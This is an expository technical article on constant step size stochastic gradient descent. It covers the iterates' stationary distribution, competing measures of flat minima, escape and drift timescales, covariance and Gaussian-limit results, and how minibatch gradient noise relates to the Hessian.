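# Constant step size stochastic gradient descent: its long-run distribution and its preference for flat minima

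## What constant step size SGD is and what flat minima are

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training neural networks. It changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each computed from a few randomly chosen training examples instead of the whole data set. If the user shrinks the step size over time at a suitable rate, the parameters can settle at a point. If the step size stays constant, they normally keep jittering. Where they spend their time in the long run matters for neural networks because very many parameter settings fit the training data about equally well. The loss rises steeply around some of these settings and only slowly around others, which are called flat minima. There is some evidence that SGD tends to end up at flat minima, and researchers have written many theoretical papers on whether the jitter is the reason.

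### The update

Write x for the vector of the model's d parameters and ℓᵢ(x) for the model's error on the i-th of n training examples. The training loss is the average

L(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(x).

Ordinary gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L(x), which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves a short way in the opposite direction. Every such step needs a pass through all n examples. SGD instead draws a random minibatch of B examples and averages their gradients. Over all possible draws the minibatch gradient has the right mean, so it equals the full gradient plus an error ε(k) with mean zero, and the update is

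x(k+1) = x(k) − η [∇L(x(k)) + ε(k)].

The number η is the step size, also known as the learning rate. An SGD step can take much less computation than a full gradient step. The survey *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives the example of a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one. The full gradient then takes ten times as much computation and contains nothing new, while an SGD step takes the same amount as before.

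### Why a constant step does not settle

The same survey illustrates the problem with an example from Bertsekas. There is a single parameter x, and each ℓᵢ is a parabola. The minima of these parabolas are spaced evenly between −1 and 1, so the average loss has its minimum at 0. Far to the left of −1, every example moves x to the right, so every step makes progress. Between −1 and 1, different examples move x in different directions, and a random draw can easily move it away from 0. Even at x = 0, where the full gradient is zero, the next update moves x by η times the gradient of the example drawn.

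*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* gives a bound on the expected excess loss for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is at least some c > 0 everywhere and in every direction. With a small constant η, the bound shrinks geometrically, at a rate set by 1 − ηc, until it levels off at a floor of ηβM/(2c), where β is an upper limit on the curvature and M is an upper limit on the variance of the noise at the minimum. The floor exists because the gradient, and so the progress per step, goes to zero near the minimum while the noise does not. Halving η halves the floor and roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach it.

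Robbins and Monro, who introduced this kind of recursion in 1951, used step sizes η(k) that satisfy Σ η(k) = ∞ and Σ η(k)² < ∞. The infinite sum lets the iterates travel as far as necessary. The finite sum of squares bounds the accumulated noise, since step k adds variance in proportion to η(k)². Steps proportional to 1/k meet both conditions, and with a suitable constant the expected excess loss falls like 1/k.

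The argument against a constant step depends on the noise persisting. If the model fits every training example exactly (interpolation), each ℓᵢ has zero gradient at the minimum, so the minibatch noise vanishes there and SGD with a constant step can converge to a point. Large networks often come close to this case, so the theory of long-run jitter applies less directly to them.

If the noise persists, a stationary distribution describes the long-run behavior of SGD, instead of a limit point. A distribution π is stationary if drawing x from π and applying one SGD update gives a new x that also has distribution π. The iterates in a single run keep moving even though their distribution no longer changes. *Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent for Probabilistic Modeling* (2018) describes the failure to converge in the same way, noting that π is in general not concentrated at one point.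 The iterates form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. In *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017) proved that for strongly convex losses and small enough η, this chain approaches a unique π exponentially fast from any starting point. The iterates then oscillate around the mean of π, at a typical distance of order √η.

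When the loss has many minima, π is easiest to understand as the fraction of steps that the iterates spend in each region over a long run. In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) study the average of this fraction as the number of steps goes to infinity. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (2020) proves, under its own assumptions, that a unique stationary distribution exists for non-convex losses too. However, Azizian and colleagues point out that convergence to a single π generally requires noise with a density, roughly noise that can take a continuous range of values, and minibatches from a finite data set supply only finitely many. There may then be several stationary distributions, and the long-run behavior can depend on the starting point.

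### Three measures of flatness

At a minimum x* the gradient is zero, so the shape of the loss nearby depends on its second derivatives. The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of these, and for a small displacement δ

L(x* + δ) ≈ L(x*) + ½ δᵀHδ.

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along d perpendicular directions. At a minimum none of them is negative; a large one means a steep wall and one near zero a direction in which the loss hardly changes. To call a minimum flat or sharp one has to boil d numbers down to one, and there are three common ways of doing it:

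- The trace of H is the sum of the eigenvalues. A random displacement with variance s² in every coordinate raises the loss by ½s² times the trace on average.
- The largest eigenvalue gives the rise in the worst direction.
- The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. The region in which the loss stays within a small fixed amount of its minimum is an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to 1/√(det H), so a small determinant means a roomy minimum.

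These can disagree even with two parameters. Take three minima with equal loss:

| Minimum | Curvatures | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| C | 10 and 0.1 | 10.1 | 10 | 1 |

A is flatter than B when measured by the trace, but sharper when measured by the largest eigenvalue. C is flatter than both when measured by the determinant. The loss rises most steeply around C in one direction, but the low-loss region is so long in the other direction that it has four times the area of the region around B.

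Measures of flatness can disagree more in higher dimensions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, note that the largest eigenvalue lies between the trace divided by d, the number of parameters, and the trace itself. For a network with a million parameters, these bounds differ by a factor of a million. The determinant can also fail to distinguish one minimum from another. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain that if a model with d parameters fits n numerical targets exactly, the solutions typically form a smooth surface of dimension d − n, called a manifold of minima. With a million parameters and 50,000 targets, every solution has 950,000 directions of zero curvature, so the determinant is zero at all of them. Comparing volumes then requires a more refined measure, such as the product of the positive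 eigenvalues alone.

The literature has not settled on one measure. The trace is the leading choice according to *Flatness After All?* (2025), which itself argues for a different function of the Hessian. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) shows that the choice can reverse a conclusion: whether flat solutions of a matrix factorisation problem must be "balanced" between the factors depends on the measure of sharpness. And Josz (2025), in *On the geometry of flat minima*, gives a small function on which all three measures fail,

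f(x₁, x₂) = x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴.

Every point with x₂ = 0 is a minimum with curvatures 0 and 2, so all these minima are equally flat by the trace, largest eigenvalue or determinant of the Hessian. But the fourth-order term makes the valley narrower away from the origin, and gradient descent with slowly shrinking steps drifts to the origin. Some networks have no Hessian at their minima because they contain units with a kink in their response. Rescaling a network's parameters can also change all three measures without changing the network's predictions, which makes it harder to claim that flatness itself makes a model better.

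### How the question arose

The idea that flat minima are desirable is older than the idea that SGD finds them. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that the weights at a flat minimum can be stated with fewer digits than those at a sharp one without a sharp rise in error, so the network takes fewer bits to describe. By the principle of minimum description length, a network with a shorter description should do better on new data. Hinton and van Camp made a related proposal in 1993, but it required a good guess in advance about how the weights are distributed.

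Hochreiter and Schmidhuber measured flatness with a box around the weight vector. Its half-width along each axis was how far that weight could move, with all the weights moving together, without pushing the error past a tolerance. The number of bits is minus the sum of the logarithms of the half-widths. This measures volume and is most similar to the determinant. Their algorithm minimised the training error plus a multiple of this bit count. On a noisy classification task with 200 training points, where no method could get below 9.27 per cent error, ten networks trained in the ordinary way ended between 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points above that limit, while ten trained with the flatness term ended at most 0.25 points above it. The experiments were tiny by later standards, and they tested an explicit flatness term. Ordinary training in these experiments did not find the good solutions without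 it.

A longer article followed in 1997, but the subject received little further attention until 2016, when Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues published *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They reported that training with small batches led to flatter minima than training with large ones at similar training loss, and suggested gradient noise as the cause. They measured the largest rise in loss within a small box around the minimum, which is related to the largest eigenvalue, so the two founding papers defined "flat" slightly differently. The 2016 result raised the question of why SGD would end in a flatter minimum when many minima have nearly equal training loss and its update contains no term that rewards low curvature.

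One possible answer is that the stationary distribution gives flat minima more weight because there is more room around them at any given level of loss. Another is that noise makes the iterates leave sharp minima sooner than flat ones. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this explanation, which treats minibatch noise as a kind of temperature, to several papers from 2018 onwards. SGD may also stay in one valley, while jitter across the valley slowly pushes it along the floor towards places where the walls are less steep. Finally, a minimum may be too sharp for the step size, so that each step overshoots by more than the last and the iterates cannot stay there, even without noise.

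SGD may not favour flat minima in general. Xu and colleagues analysed a network of purely linear layers trained on noisy targets, replacing SGD with a modified loss that approximates its average behaviour. In that model, SGD favours minima where the gradients fluctuate least. These are the flattest minima (by trace) only if the noise in the targets is equally strong in every output; otherwise SGD picks a sharper minimum than necessary.

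### How long each process takes

The proposed mechanisms work at very different speeds when η is small. To describe the difference, we define the basin of a minimum as the set of starting points from which gradient descent without noise leads to that minimum.

With step size η, SGD takes about 1/η steps to settle within a basin. Near a minimum with curvature h, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh on average, so the effect of the starting point fades over roughly 1/(ηh) steps. This estimate holds when the loss is approximately quadratic near the minimum. For convex losses that are flatter there, growing like the m-th power of the distance with m > 2, Zhang, Mao and Mukherjee (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Constant-Stepsize SGD at Flat Minima*, could guarantee only the slower contraction factor 1 − cη^(m−1), where c is a positive constant.

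SGD with step size η takes about 1/η² steps to move a fixed distance along a manifold of minima, if the noise persists there. Li and colleagues explain that the iterates fluctuate across the valley at distances of order √η. These fluctuations cancel out to first order, but because the valley changes shape along its length, their squares add an average push of order η along the valley floor to the gradient. Each step multiplies this push by η, so the drift is of order η² per step.

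Crossing from one basin to another takes about exp(constant/η) steps. To climb out, the iterates need roughly 1/η steps in which the noise outweighs the downhill pull. Each of these is modestly unlikely, and the probabilities multiply. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, derived this scaling for the time SGD needs to reach the global minimum. For Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each direction, the constant is 2/σ² times a height in loss that the iterates have to climb. Their example is a function of two variables with three basins in a row, where SGD starts in the middle basin and the global minimum is in one of the outer two. The average time depends on the climb out of the *other* outer basin, because some runs fall into it first and take very long to return. In 500 simulated runs at each of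 several step sizes, the average time grew exponentially in 1/η at close to the predicted rate.

With every constant set to 1, the numbers of steps look like this:

| η | Relaxing in a basin (1/η) | Moving along a manifold (1/η²) | Crossing between basins (exp(1/η)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | about 22,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 | about 3 × 10⁴³ |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 10⁴³⁴ |

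The constants matter a good deal at realistic step sizes. If a low barrier or strong noise makes the constant in the exponent 0.05 instead of 1, crossing at η = 0.01 takes only about 150 steps, far fewer than drifting along the valley. The table can't cover overshooting at sharp minima, because overshooting depends on η times the curvature being large, while these estimates describe what happens as η goes to zero with the curvature fixed.

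For small steps and barriers of any height, though, a training run ends long before the iterates have sampled the basins in their long-run proportions. The stationary distribution may then describe the jitter inside one basin well but give little information about which basin the run ends in. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which small step sizes led to equally good solutions, given more training time. They conclude that if such runs could not have moved between basins, some mechanism must be able to improve the solution within a single basin.

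## How the iterates spread around a single minimum

While SGD stays in one basin, its iterates form a cloud around the minimum. If the loss curves upwards in every direction there, we can calculate the cloud's size and shape from the step size, the curvatures and the covariance of the gradient noise. The calculation also shows when the average loss in the cloud depends on how sharp the minimum is.

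### The covariance equation

Write δ = x − x* for the deviation from the minimum x*. Close to x* the gradient is approximately Hδ, so the SGD update becomes

δ(k+1) = (I − ηH) δ(k) − η ε(k),

where I is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies the old deviation by I − ηH and adds a fresh shock. The old deviation shrinks if η times every curvature lies between 0 and 2.

Let S be the covariance matrix of δ under the stationary distribution π, and let C be the covariance matrix of the noise ε. The shock has mean zero wherever the iterate happens to be, so the two terms on the right are uncorrelated and their covariances add up to

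(I − ηH) S (I − ηH) + η²C.

One more step leaves π unchanged, so this sum must equal S. Multiplying out, cancelling S and dividing by η gives the covariance equation

HS + SH − ηHSH = ηC.

Dieuleveut and colleagues proved that the equation holds exactly for quadratic losses with suitably regular noise, at any step size below 2 divided by the largest curvature. The noise may vary with position, in which case C is its average over π. In linear regression, for example, the noise has a constant part and a part that grows with the distance from the minimum. For losses that are only approximately quadratic, the equation is accurate when η is small.

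In coordinates along the eigenvectors of H, with curvatures h₁, …, h_d, the matrix equation splits into one ordinary equation per entry, with solution

Sᵢⱼ = ηCᵢⱼ / (hᵢ + hⱼ − ηhᵢhⱼ).

### One dimension, and what happens near the stability limit

With a single parameter, curvature h and noise variance σ², the solution is

variance = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh)).

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, derive the same formula by adding up past shocks. A shock from j steps ago has weight (1 − ηh)^j, so the variance is η²σ² times a geometric series in (1 − ηh)². Multiplying the variance by h/2 gives the average excess loss, ησ²/(2(2 − ηh)).

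For η = 0.1 and σ² = 1 the numbers are:

| Curvature h | Multiplier 1 − ηh | Variance | Small-step approximation ησ²/(2h) | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.053 | 0.050 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.053 | 0.0026 | 0.50 |

At h = 1 the pull towards the minimum is weak, and a shock fades over roughly ten steps. At h = 10 each step cancels the old deviation, so only the latest shock remains. At h = 19 each step overshoots and carries the iterate to the other side of the minimum, at nine tenths of its previous distance. The iterates then spread exactly as widely as at h = 1, but the loss rises 19 times as steeply, so the average excess loss is 19 times as large.

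So sharper minima confine the iterates more tightly only up to h = 1/η. Beyond that the spread grows, and it becomes infinite at h = 2/η. (If the curvature varies between minibatches, this can happen at a smaller h.) In the small-step approximation, the spread instead keeps shrinking as h grows, and at h = 19 it is too small by a factor of 20. Results that fix the curvature and let η go to zero are therefore a poor guide to the sharpest directions of a network trained with large steps.

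### Whether the average loss depends on curvature

When ηh is small in every direction, the term ηHSH is negligible, and the covariance equation reduces to HS + SH = ηC. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) derives this equation by replacing SGD with a continuous-time process. The derivation assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that its covariance is constant near the minimum, that the steps are small enough for the continuous-time approximation, and that the loss is quadratic with positive curvature in every direction. In a linear regression on wine quality data, the predicted covariance closely matched the measured one.

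The average excess loss in the cloud is ½ tr(HS). Taking the trace of both sides of HS + SH = ηC gives tr(HS) = (η/2) tr C, so

average excess loss = (η/4) tr C.

The Hessian no longer appears in the expression for the average loss, so curvature can affect that loss only by affecting the noise. The following two cases show how much this effect matters.

Suppose the noise has the same variance σ² in all d directions. Then S = (ησ²/2)H⁻¹, so the iterates spread more in directions where the loss curves less. The wider spread offsets the lower curvature, so every direction contributes ησ²/4 to the excess loss. The total is ηdσ²/4 whether the minimum is flat or sharp.

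Now suppose that C = cH for some constant c, which is roughly true for a maximum-likelihood fit of a model that describes its data well. Steeper directions now receive stronger shocks, which exactly offset the stronger pull toward the minimum. The solution is S = (ηc/2)I, so the iterates spread equally in every direction. The average excess loss is (ηc/4) tr H, which is now higher for sharper minima, as measured by the trace.

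The next table applies both formulas to minima with two parameters, for η = 0.01 and σ² = c = 1:

| Curvatures | Variances, equal noise | Excess loss, equal noise | Variances, C = cH | Excess loss, C = cH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 1 | 0.001 and 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 and 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 and 4 | 0.00125 and 0.00125 | 0.005 | 0.005 and 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 0.0005 and 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 and 0.005 | 0.025 |

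The average loss describes how the iterates behave while they stay near a minimum. A higher average loss does not by itself make SGD leave, so comparing basins requires further arguments about volume and escape. Still, the table shows that a claim about flatness and SGD is incomplete unless it specifies the noise.

Mandt and colleagues also cared about the cloud's shape because they wanted to use SGD iterates as samples from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of plausible parameters given n data points. If the loss is the average negative log-posterior, the posterior has covariance H⁻¹/n near the minimum. Equal noise gives the cloud exactly this shape, and the step size η = 2/(nσ²) gives it the right scale. Noise with C = cH produces a round cloud, which no single step size can correct unless all the curvatures are equal.

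They also worked out how step size, batch size and momentum change the cloud. With minibatches of B examples, the noise covariance is proportional to 1/B, so S depends on the step size η and the batch size only through the ratio η/B. Momentum, which makes each step partly repeat the previous one, multiplies S by a constant without changing its shape. These rules come from the small-step equation. In the exact equation, η also appears in the term ηHSH, so doubling both η and B changes the cloud.

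### The mean moves to the less curved side

For a quadratic loss, the long-run mean of the iterates is x*. Most losses curve more on one side of the minimum than on the other, which shifts the mean away from x*.

In one dimension, let a be the third derivative of the loss at the minimum. The gradient nearby is approximately hδ + ½aδ². Under π the mean of x stays the same from one step to the next, so the average gradient must be zero:

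h E[δ] + ½a E[δ²] = 0.

At small η the average squared deviation is about ησ²/(2h), and therefore

E[δ] ≈ −aησ²/(4h²).

If a is positive, the curvature increases to the right and the mean lies to the left of the minimum. Iterates return more slowly from the shallower left side, so they spend more time there.

Hu and colleagues give an example in which the direction of the shift holds without relying on the small-step approximation. Their loss is x²/2 + b(sin x − x) with 0 < b < 1, which has its only minimum at 0. Its third derivative there is −b, so the curvature decreases to the right. With Gaussian noise and any step size up to 1/(1 + b), the stationary mean is b(1 − E[cos x]), which is positive. For small η it is about bησ²/4, matching the general formula.

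In several dimensions the same argument gives

E[δ] ≈ −½ H⁻¹ ∇tr(H(x)S),

where the gradient acts on the Hessian at x* and S stays constant. Dieuleveut and colleagues proved an expansion of this form with an error of order η², although the formula printed in the 2018 version of their paper lacks the factor −½. If C = cH, the shift is −(ηc/4)H⁻¹∇tr H, so the noise pushes the mean towards places where the Hessian has a smaller trace. The same kind of push, of order η, makes SGD drift along a manifold of minima. Around an isolated minimum the ordinary gradient balances it after a distance of order η.

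The shift in the mean is small compared with the jitter of the iterates. With h = a = σ² = 1 and η = 0.01, the mean moves by 0.0025, while the iterates have a standard deviation of about 0.07. The shift is too small to notice in a single iterate, but it matters when the iterates are averaged, because averaging reduces the jitter and leaves the shift. For example, an exponential moving average can keep 99 per cent of the old average at each step and add 1 per cent of the new iterate. For a quadratic loss with ηh = 0.1, the formula of Hu and colleagues gives this average about 9 per cent of the variance of the iterates. When the loss shifts the mean of the iterates, the average settles around the shifted mean.

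Dieuleveut and colleagues remove most of the shift by running SGD twice, with step sizes η and 2η, and averaging the iterates of each run. The second average is off by about twice as much as the first, so doubling the first and subtracting the second cancels the error of order η and leaves one of order η².

The shift is a real but limited preference for flatness. It acts within a single basin, vanishes as η goes to zero, and gives no reason to expect SGD to be in one basin rather than another.

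### When the cloud is Gaussian

For small η, a central limit argument shows that the distribution is approximately Gaussian, which the covariance equation alone cannot establish because it determines only the second moments. The deviation from the minimum is a weighted sum of past shocks, of which about 1/(ηh) still matter. Each has size of order η, so the sum has a standard deviation of order η × √(1/η) = √η. As η shrinks, the sum includes more terms, and its limiting shape depends only on the mean and covariance of a single shock.

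Pflug (1986), in *Stochastic Minimization with Constant Step-Size*, proved a Gaussian limit of this kind. The order of the limits matters. The number of steps goes to infinity first, so that the iterates reach π, and then η goes to zero. Chen, Mou and Maguluri (2021), in *Stationary Behavior of Constant Stepsize SGD Type Algorithms*, take the same two limits for smooth, strongly convex losses. They assume that the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution wherever the iterate is, with a positive definite covariance. The rescaled deviation δ/√η then converges to a distribution that solves an integral equation. One solution is the Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, where HΣ + ΣH = C. They prove that it is the only solution in one dimension, and in several dimensions when H and C are both the identity matrix. In other cases they assume that it is.

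Real minibatch noise depends on position, so the noise assumption is a serious restriction. Dieuleveut and colleagues drop it but require more smoothness: bounded derivatives of the loss from the second to the fifth order, a noise covariance that varies smoothly, and further conditions on the gradients of single examples. They obtain the mean and covariance of π, each with an error of order η², but no new result about its full shape. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* proves a central limit theorem without convexity, but the theorem concerns the average of many iterates at a fixed step size and does not imply that the distribution of individual iterates is Gaussian.

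None of these limits bounds the error of the approximation at a given η. Recent work measures this error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to be moved to turn one distribution into the other. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constant-Stepsize Stochastic Approximation*, proved that δ/√η is within order √η log(1/η) of its Gaussian limit when the noise has a finite third moment. Seo (2026), in *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD*, removed the logarithm. Seo's theorem requires a smooth, strongly convex loss whose Hessian changes at a bounded rate. The noise must be bounded and must not depend on the iterate, but successive noise terms may depend on each other if the dependence decays exponentially. The sum of the noise covariances at all time lags then replaces C and must be positive definite.

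In the original units, the error is of order η, while the iterates spread over a width of order √η. At η = 0.01, up to constants, the error is 0.01 and the width is 0.1.

No general theorem can improve on this rate. When the loss has a non-zero third derivative, the mean shifts by an amount of order η, and dividing by √η leaves a discrepancy of order √η. Seo found another source of error in the dependence between noise terms. In Seo's example, the noise takes the values ±1 and ±2 and is built from fair coin flips, each of which affects two successive terms. The noise is symmetric and uncorrelated across time, so its covariances equal those of independent noise. But the sign of one term helps predict the size of the next, and this alone skews the iterates enough to produce an error of order √η.

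These error bounds work well for typical deviations but badly for rare ones. Wang and colleagues also bound the Gaussian approximation's error in the probability that the deviation in a given direction exceeds a. After a long run, this error is at most of order η^(3/4) √(log(1/η)) / a. For fixed a, the Gaussian probability shrinks like exp(−constant/η), which is far smaller than the bound. The Gaussian approximation may therefore describe typical deviations very well and still give the wrong frequency for the large deviations that take SGD into another basin.

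### Minima flatter than quadratic

The Gaussian limit needs positive curvature. Suppose instead that the loss near a minimum at 0 is |x|^m/m with m > 2, so that the curvature at the minimum is zero and the formula ησ²/(2h) gives infinity. At distance s the gradient is s^(m−1), and SGD needs about s^(2−m)/η steps to come back from there. Over that many steps the shocks add up to a displacement of order √η · s^(1−m/2). The cloud extends to the distance at which this displacement equals s, which is

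s = η^(1/m).

*An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* gives an upper bound of order η^(1/m) on the mean distance from a unique minimum, without requiring convexity. Chen and colleagues simulated SGD on x⁴/4 and found that the distributions for different step sizes agreed when deviations were divided by η^(1/4), but not when they were divided by √η. The log density was linear in the fourth power of the rescaled deviation, whereas a Gaussian's would be linear in the square. Wang and colleagues derived the limiting distribution in one dimension, with an error bound, but had to assume two unproved conjectures.

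In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved the limit without those conjectures and in any number of dimensions. Their loss is convex and has the same exponent m in every direction. Near the minimum, a single term L₀ of degree m dominates it. The noise must not vanish at the minimum, and there are conditions on its regularity and on the growth of the loss far away. As η goes to zero, the rescaled deviation δ/η^(1/m) then converges to the stationary distribution of

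dY = −∇L₀(Y) dt + C^(1/2) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time version of a random walk. In one dimension this distribution has a density proportional to exp(−2L₀(y)/σ²). It is Gaussian for m = 2, and for larger m it has a flatter top and thinner tails. The theorem does not come with an error rate.

For m = 4 and L = x⁴/4, the density of x itself is approximately proportional to

exp(−x⁴ / (2ησ²)).

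From this one can calculate a standard deviation of about 0.69 (ησ²)^(1/4). Halving the width of the cloud requires a step size 16 times smaller, compared with 4 times smaller at a quadratic minimum. For σ² = 1 the widths are:

| η | Standard deviation for x²/2 | Standard deviation for x⁴/4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.22 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0071 | 0.069 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00071 | 0.022 |

The iterates spread much further around the flatter minimum, but their average excess loss is lower, at ησ²/8 instead of ησ²/4. For a general exponent m, it is ησ²/(2m). The earlier result that equal noise gives the same excess loss at every minimum therefore holds only among quadratic minima.

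The effect of the starting point also fades more slowly. Zhang and colleagues guarantee a contraction factor of 1 − cη^(m−1), which is 1 − cη³ for m = 4, where c is now a positive constant that depends on the problem. The exponent makes sense in the region closest to the minimum. A typical shock moves the iterate by about η, and the curvature at that distance is of order η^(m−2). One step contracts by η times the curvature, which is of order η^(m−1).

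This worst-case guarantee is probably pessimistic. The iterates spend most of their time at distances of order η^(1/4), where the pull is much stronger. In the rescaled variable x/η^(1/4), the update of Chen and colleagues has a pull proportional to η^(3/2), which suggests that about η^(−3/2) steps are enough. With all constants set to 1 and η = 0.01, that is 1,000 steps, compared with a million from the proved factor and 100 at a quadratic minimum.

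Zhang and colleagues illustrate the scaling by estimating a median when data are scarce around it. SGD then gets little information about which way to move near the median, so the loss is very flat there. In their example with m = 4, the gradient is x³/2 and the noise variance at the median is 1/8, which gives a limiting density proportional to exp(−2y⁴). They calculated the stationary distribution exactly on a grid of possible values instead of simulating it. The error scaled as η^(1/m) for several values of m, and for m = 4 the rescaled distribution approached the predicted density. The theorem does not strictly cover this example because the loss for a single data point has a kink.

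A minimum with a small but positive curvature lies between the two regimes. For L = hx²/2 + x⁴/4, the quadratic term dominates as η → 0, and the cloud becomes Gaussian with width proportional to √η. This description is accurate only if the cloud stays where the quadratic term is larger, which requires ησ² to be well below 4h². With h = 0.01 and σ² = 1, the step size has to be far smaller than 0.0004. At ordinary step sizes such a minimum behaves like a quartic one, and its Hessian is a poor guide to how far the iterates spread.

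The exponent can also differ between directions. Zhang and colleagues show that if the loss is a sum of separate functions of each coordinate, coordinate i has its own width η^(1/mᵢ), and the largest exponent determines the guaranteed rate of convergence. With exponents 2 and 4 and η = 0.0001, the widths are of order 0.01 and 0.1, so the cloud is about ten times as long as it is wide, and the ratio grows as η shrinks. Along a manifold of minima the loss does not rise at all, so nothing limits the spread in that direction and there is no stationary cloud around a single point.

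## The noise from minibatches and the diffusion that stands in for SGD

The average loss around a minimum depends on the minimum's sharpness only if the covariance C of the gradient noise does. We can calculate C from the gradients of the individual training examples. How C relates to the Hessian depends on the loss function and on how well the model fits its data.

Once we know C, we can also replace SGD with a diffusion, a continuous-time random process that is easier to analyse. Much of the theory of flat minima relies on this replacement, but the proofs that justify it cover only limited stretches of training.

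### The covariance of a minibatch gradient

Write gᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ(x) for the gradient of example i. The gradient of one randomly drawn example has mean ∇L and covariance (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ − ∇L∇Lᵀ. Averaging B independent draws divides the covariance by B:

C(x) = (1/B) [ (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ − ∇L∇Lᵀ ].

If no example can appear twice in a minibatch, the noise covariance has a further factor of (n − B)/(n − 1). *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (Mori, Ziyin and colleagues, 2021) includes this factor and then drops it. The factor is zero when B = n, where SGD becomes ordinary gradient descent, but it is 0.997 for n = 50,000 and B = 128.

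The formula for C holds at every x. Approximations enter only when one replaces the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ by something involving the Hessian.

### Log-likelihood losses: C ≈ H/B

Many losses have the form ℓᵢ = −log p(yᵢ|x), where p(yᵢ|x) is the probability that the model with parameters x gives to the i-th target. For these there is a short argument that the noise covariance is the Hessian divided by the batch size:

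1. Near a minimum ∇L is close to zero, so the term ∇L∇Lᵀ is negligible.
2. Differentiating −log p twice gives ∇²ℓᵢ = gᵢgᵢᵀ − ∇²p(yᵢ|x)/p(yᵢ|x).
3. If the targets really follow the model's distribution, the last term has mean zero. Averaging over targets multiplies it by p, which leaves the sum of ∇²p over all possible targets. This is the second derivative of the total probability, which is always 1.

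With enough examples, the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ is therefore close to H, and C ≈ H/B.

The third step fails if the model is misspecified. Suppose we estimate a mean x from numbers yᵢ with the loss ½(x − yᵢ)², which is the log-likelihood loss for a normal distribution with variance 1. The Hessian H is 1, but the gradients x − yᵢ have the variance v of the data, so C = v/B. If v is 4 instead of the assumed 1, C is four times H/B. In models with more parameters, misspecification can also mean that C is not proportional to H.

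The same step also fails when a network overfits. For example, a classifier might give label 1 a probability of 0.99 on each of 100 similar examples. The second derivative of the loss with respect to the classifier's output (the log-odds) is then 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for each example. If 99 of the examples have label 1 and one has label 0, the mean squared gradient is also 0.0099, as the argument requires. If all 100 have label 1, the second derivative stays the same but the mean squared gradient is 0.0001. A network that fits nearly all its training labels with high confidence is in the second case, so its gradient noise can be far weaker than H/B.

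The approximation cannot hold in general away from minima, because the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues there, which are impossible for a covariance matrix. Wu, Wang and Su (2022) make this objection in *The alignment property of SGD noise*. In *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) extend the formula to saddle points by replacing negative curvatures with their absolute values. The likelihood argument does not justify this replacement, but their formula for escape times uses it.

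Xie and colleagues also tested the approximation by training a three-layer fully connected network on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, and comparing the entries of C with those of H in coordinates along the Hessian's eigenvectors. The correlation was as high as 0.999 for trained networks, and the relation held roughly even for randomly initialised ones. A high correlation shows that C is nearly proportional to H but doesn't determine the factor. They measured the factor on a second data set, Avila, and found C ≈ 1.004 H/B. The networks were small and the data easy. The comparison plots also omit Hessian entries below 0.0001, so they don't show how well the formula works in the flattest directions.

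### Squared error: C ≈ (2L/B)H

For squared error, let fᵢ(x) be the model's output on example i and rᵢ = fᵢ(x) − yᵢ its residual. Then ℓᵢ = ½rᵢ² and gᵢ = rᵢ∇fᵢ, so

gᵢgᵢᵀ = 2ℓᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ.

Mori and colleagues drop ∇L∇Lᵀ, as before, and then assume that an example's loss is uncorrelated with the matrix ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. The average of the product is then the product of the averages, 2L times G, where G is the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. The Hessian is

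H = G + (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ∇²fᵢ,

and if the second term is small, C ≈ (2L/B)H. The noise now depends on the loss as well as on the curvature. When the model fits every target exactly, L = 0 and the noise vanishes, as it must.

In the mean-estimation example, H = 1 and 2L equals v at the minimum, so this formula gives the correct noise there for any v. That noise equals H/B only when v = 1. Away from the minimum, 2L grows by (x − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average of the data, but the true noise stays at v/B. The omitted term ∇L∇Lᵀ accounts for the whole difference.

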